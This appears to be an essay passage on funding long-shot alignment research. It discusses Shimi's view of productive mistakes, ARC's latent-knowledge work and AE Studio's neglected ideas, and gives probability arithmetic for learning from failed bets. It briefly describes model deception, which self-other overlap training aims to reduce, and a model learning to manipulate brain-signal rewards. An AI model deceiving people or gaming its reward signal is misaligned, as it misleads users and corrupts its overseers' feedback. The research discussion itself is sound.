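In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) wrote that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but still thought the field was making progress. He argued that scientists rarely solve a large problem with one clearly correct idea. Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted the planets' movements less accurately than the model it replaced. Shimi took his title from a description of the mathematician Yutaka Taniyama as having a gift for making mistakes in the right direction.

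On this view, a field needs researchers who notice different kinds of evidence more than it needs more people like its smartest member. Shimi thought Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at seeing what known physics implied. In 2022, Shimi ran Refine, an incubator for people who might bring new approaches to alignment.

Shimi's examples included ARC's earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge. He disagreed with how ARC stated the problem and with every solution it had proposed, but he valued the discussion that followed. ARC had offered prizes for solutions. One forum moderator guessed the effort took hundreds of hours and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, and knew of no entry that people considered both new and very promising.

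This case shows the main weakness of Shimi's standard. Almost any failed project starts some discussion, so a funder could call almost any of them productive. A stricter test is whether someone later used part of the failed work in a method that performed better. ARC's current plan grew out of its work on latent knowledge, but that will be much stronger evidence that the earlier work was productive if the plan works.

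Readers raised two further problems. First, many ideas that looked bad at first turned out to be great, but many others really were bad. Second, a scientist who sets out to solve one problem and solves another has still succeeded, but alignment researchers need to solve alignment. One reader supported the search for variety but warned that people who aim for it directly may abandon careful reasoning too early. Funders can avoid this by looking for promising ideas that others have ignored, without treating strangeness as a merit.

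Another reader wanted at least a few people to try to prove that alignment is impossible. David Hilbert hoped to show that mathematics was complete and consistent, until Kurt Gödel proved that no formal system of the kind Hilbert wanted could establish this. A similar proof for some class of alignment methods would be bad news, but it would free everyone working on those methods to try something else. Looking for such a proof is itself a long shot, but if someone found one, other researchers could check it.

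### AE Studio's list of neglected ideas

AE Studio began as a software consultancy and used its profits to fund research on brain-computer interfaces. In 2023, with about 150 staff, it published ten neglected ideas for alignment. They included using brain signals to reward a model, designing AI systems that people can prove safe, and persuading governments to fund alignment research.

The company supported this approach with a calculation. If 100 neglected ideas each have an independent 1 percent chance of being crucial, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. With 1,000 ideas, the chance is over 99 percent. But the 1 percent is an assumption. Nobody has measured the true chance, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. If it is 0.01 percent, 100 ideas have a 1 percent chance of including a crucial one, and 1,000 ideas have about a 10 percent chance.

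AE Studio went on to work on ideas including *self-other overlap*, which comes from research on empathy. That research suggests that people use some of the same brain activity to represent themselves and others. The company proposed an extra training goal that would make a model's internal activity when it reasons about itself more similar to its activity when it reasons about someone else. This is meant to reduce deception, since a model that deceives someone has to keep its own information separate from what it leads the other person to believe.

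This agenda is easier to test than ARC's because researchers can add the training goal to an existing model and quickly measure whether it deceives people less often. But a good score might not carry over to unfamiliar situations, let alone to a superintelligence. Anthropic's training on examples close to its own tests had the same weakness.

One commenter wanted AE Studio to consider the harm each idea might do as well as the good. Rewarding a model with brain signals, for example, could teach it to manipulate those signals. AE Studio agreed that the concern was serious, but argued that its accidental contribution to AI capabilities would be tiny compared with the industry's deliberate efforts. That answer is reasonable for a small experiment on deception, but less convincing for technology that would give AI systems detailed information about human brains.

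### Learning from so few bets

Even if all these bets had failed, we would learn little about the odds of long shots in general. Four independent bets would all fail 66 percent of the time if each had a 10 percent chance of success, and 96 percent of the time if each had a 1 percent chance. A funder who started out thinking these two figures equally likely would, after four failures, still give the 10 percent figure a 41 percent chance of being right. The actual record is even less informative, because ARC and AE Studio have not finished and people still work on agent foundations.

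Larger programmes, such as the UK's Alignment Project with its 60 grants, could eventually provide better evidence, because a long run of failures would suggest that the estimates were too high. But many of those projects are not long shots, and nobody can confirm that a method aligns a superintelligence before one exists, so funders will have to learn mainly from intermediate results.

Christiano thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months if its plan is going to fail. If a year passes without such a failure, ARC's chance of success goes up, and the size of the increase depends on what share of failures would have shown up by then. If half would have, the chance rises from 10 to 18 percent. It rises to 53 percent if nine tenths would have, but only to 11 percent if one tenth would have.

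This calculation is useful only if ARC decides beforehand what would count as failure. The clearest test is whether ARC can predict the behaviour of a small trained network more efficiently than sampling can. Christiano says explaining ARC's tiny test models would be a huge milestone, and an ARC researcher says continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".
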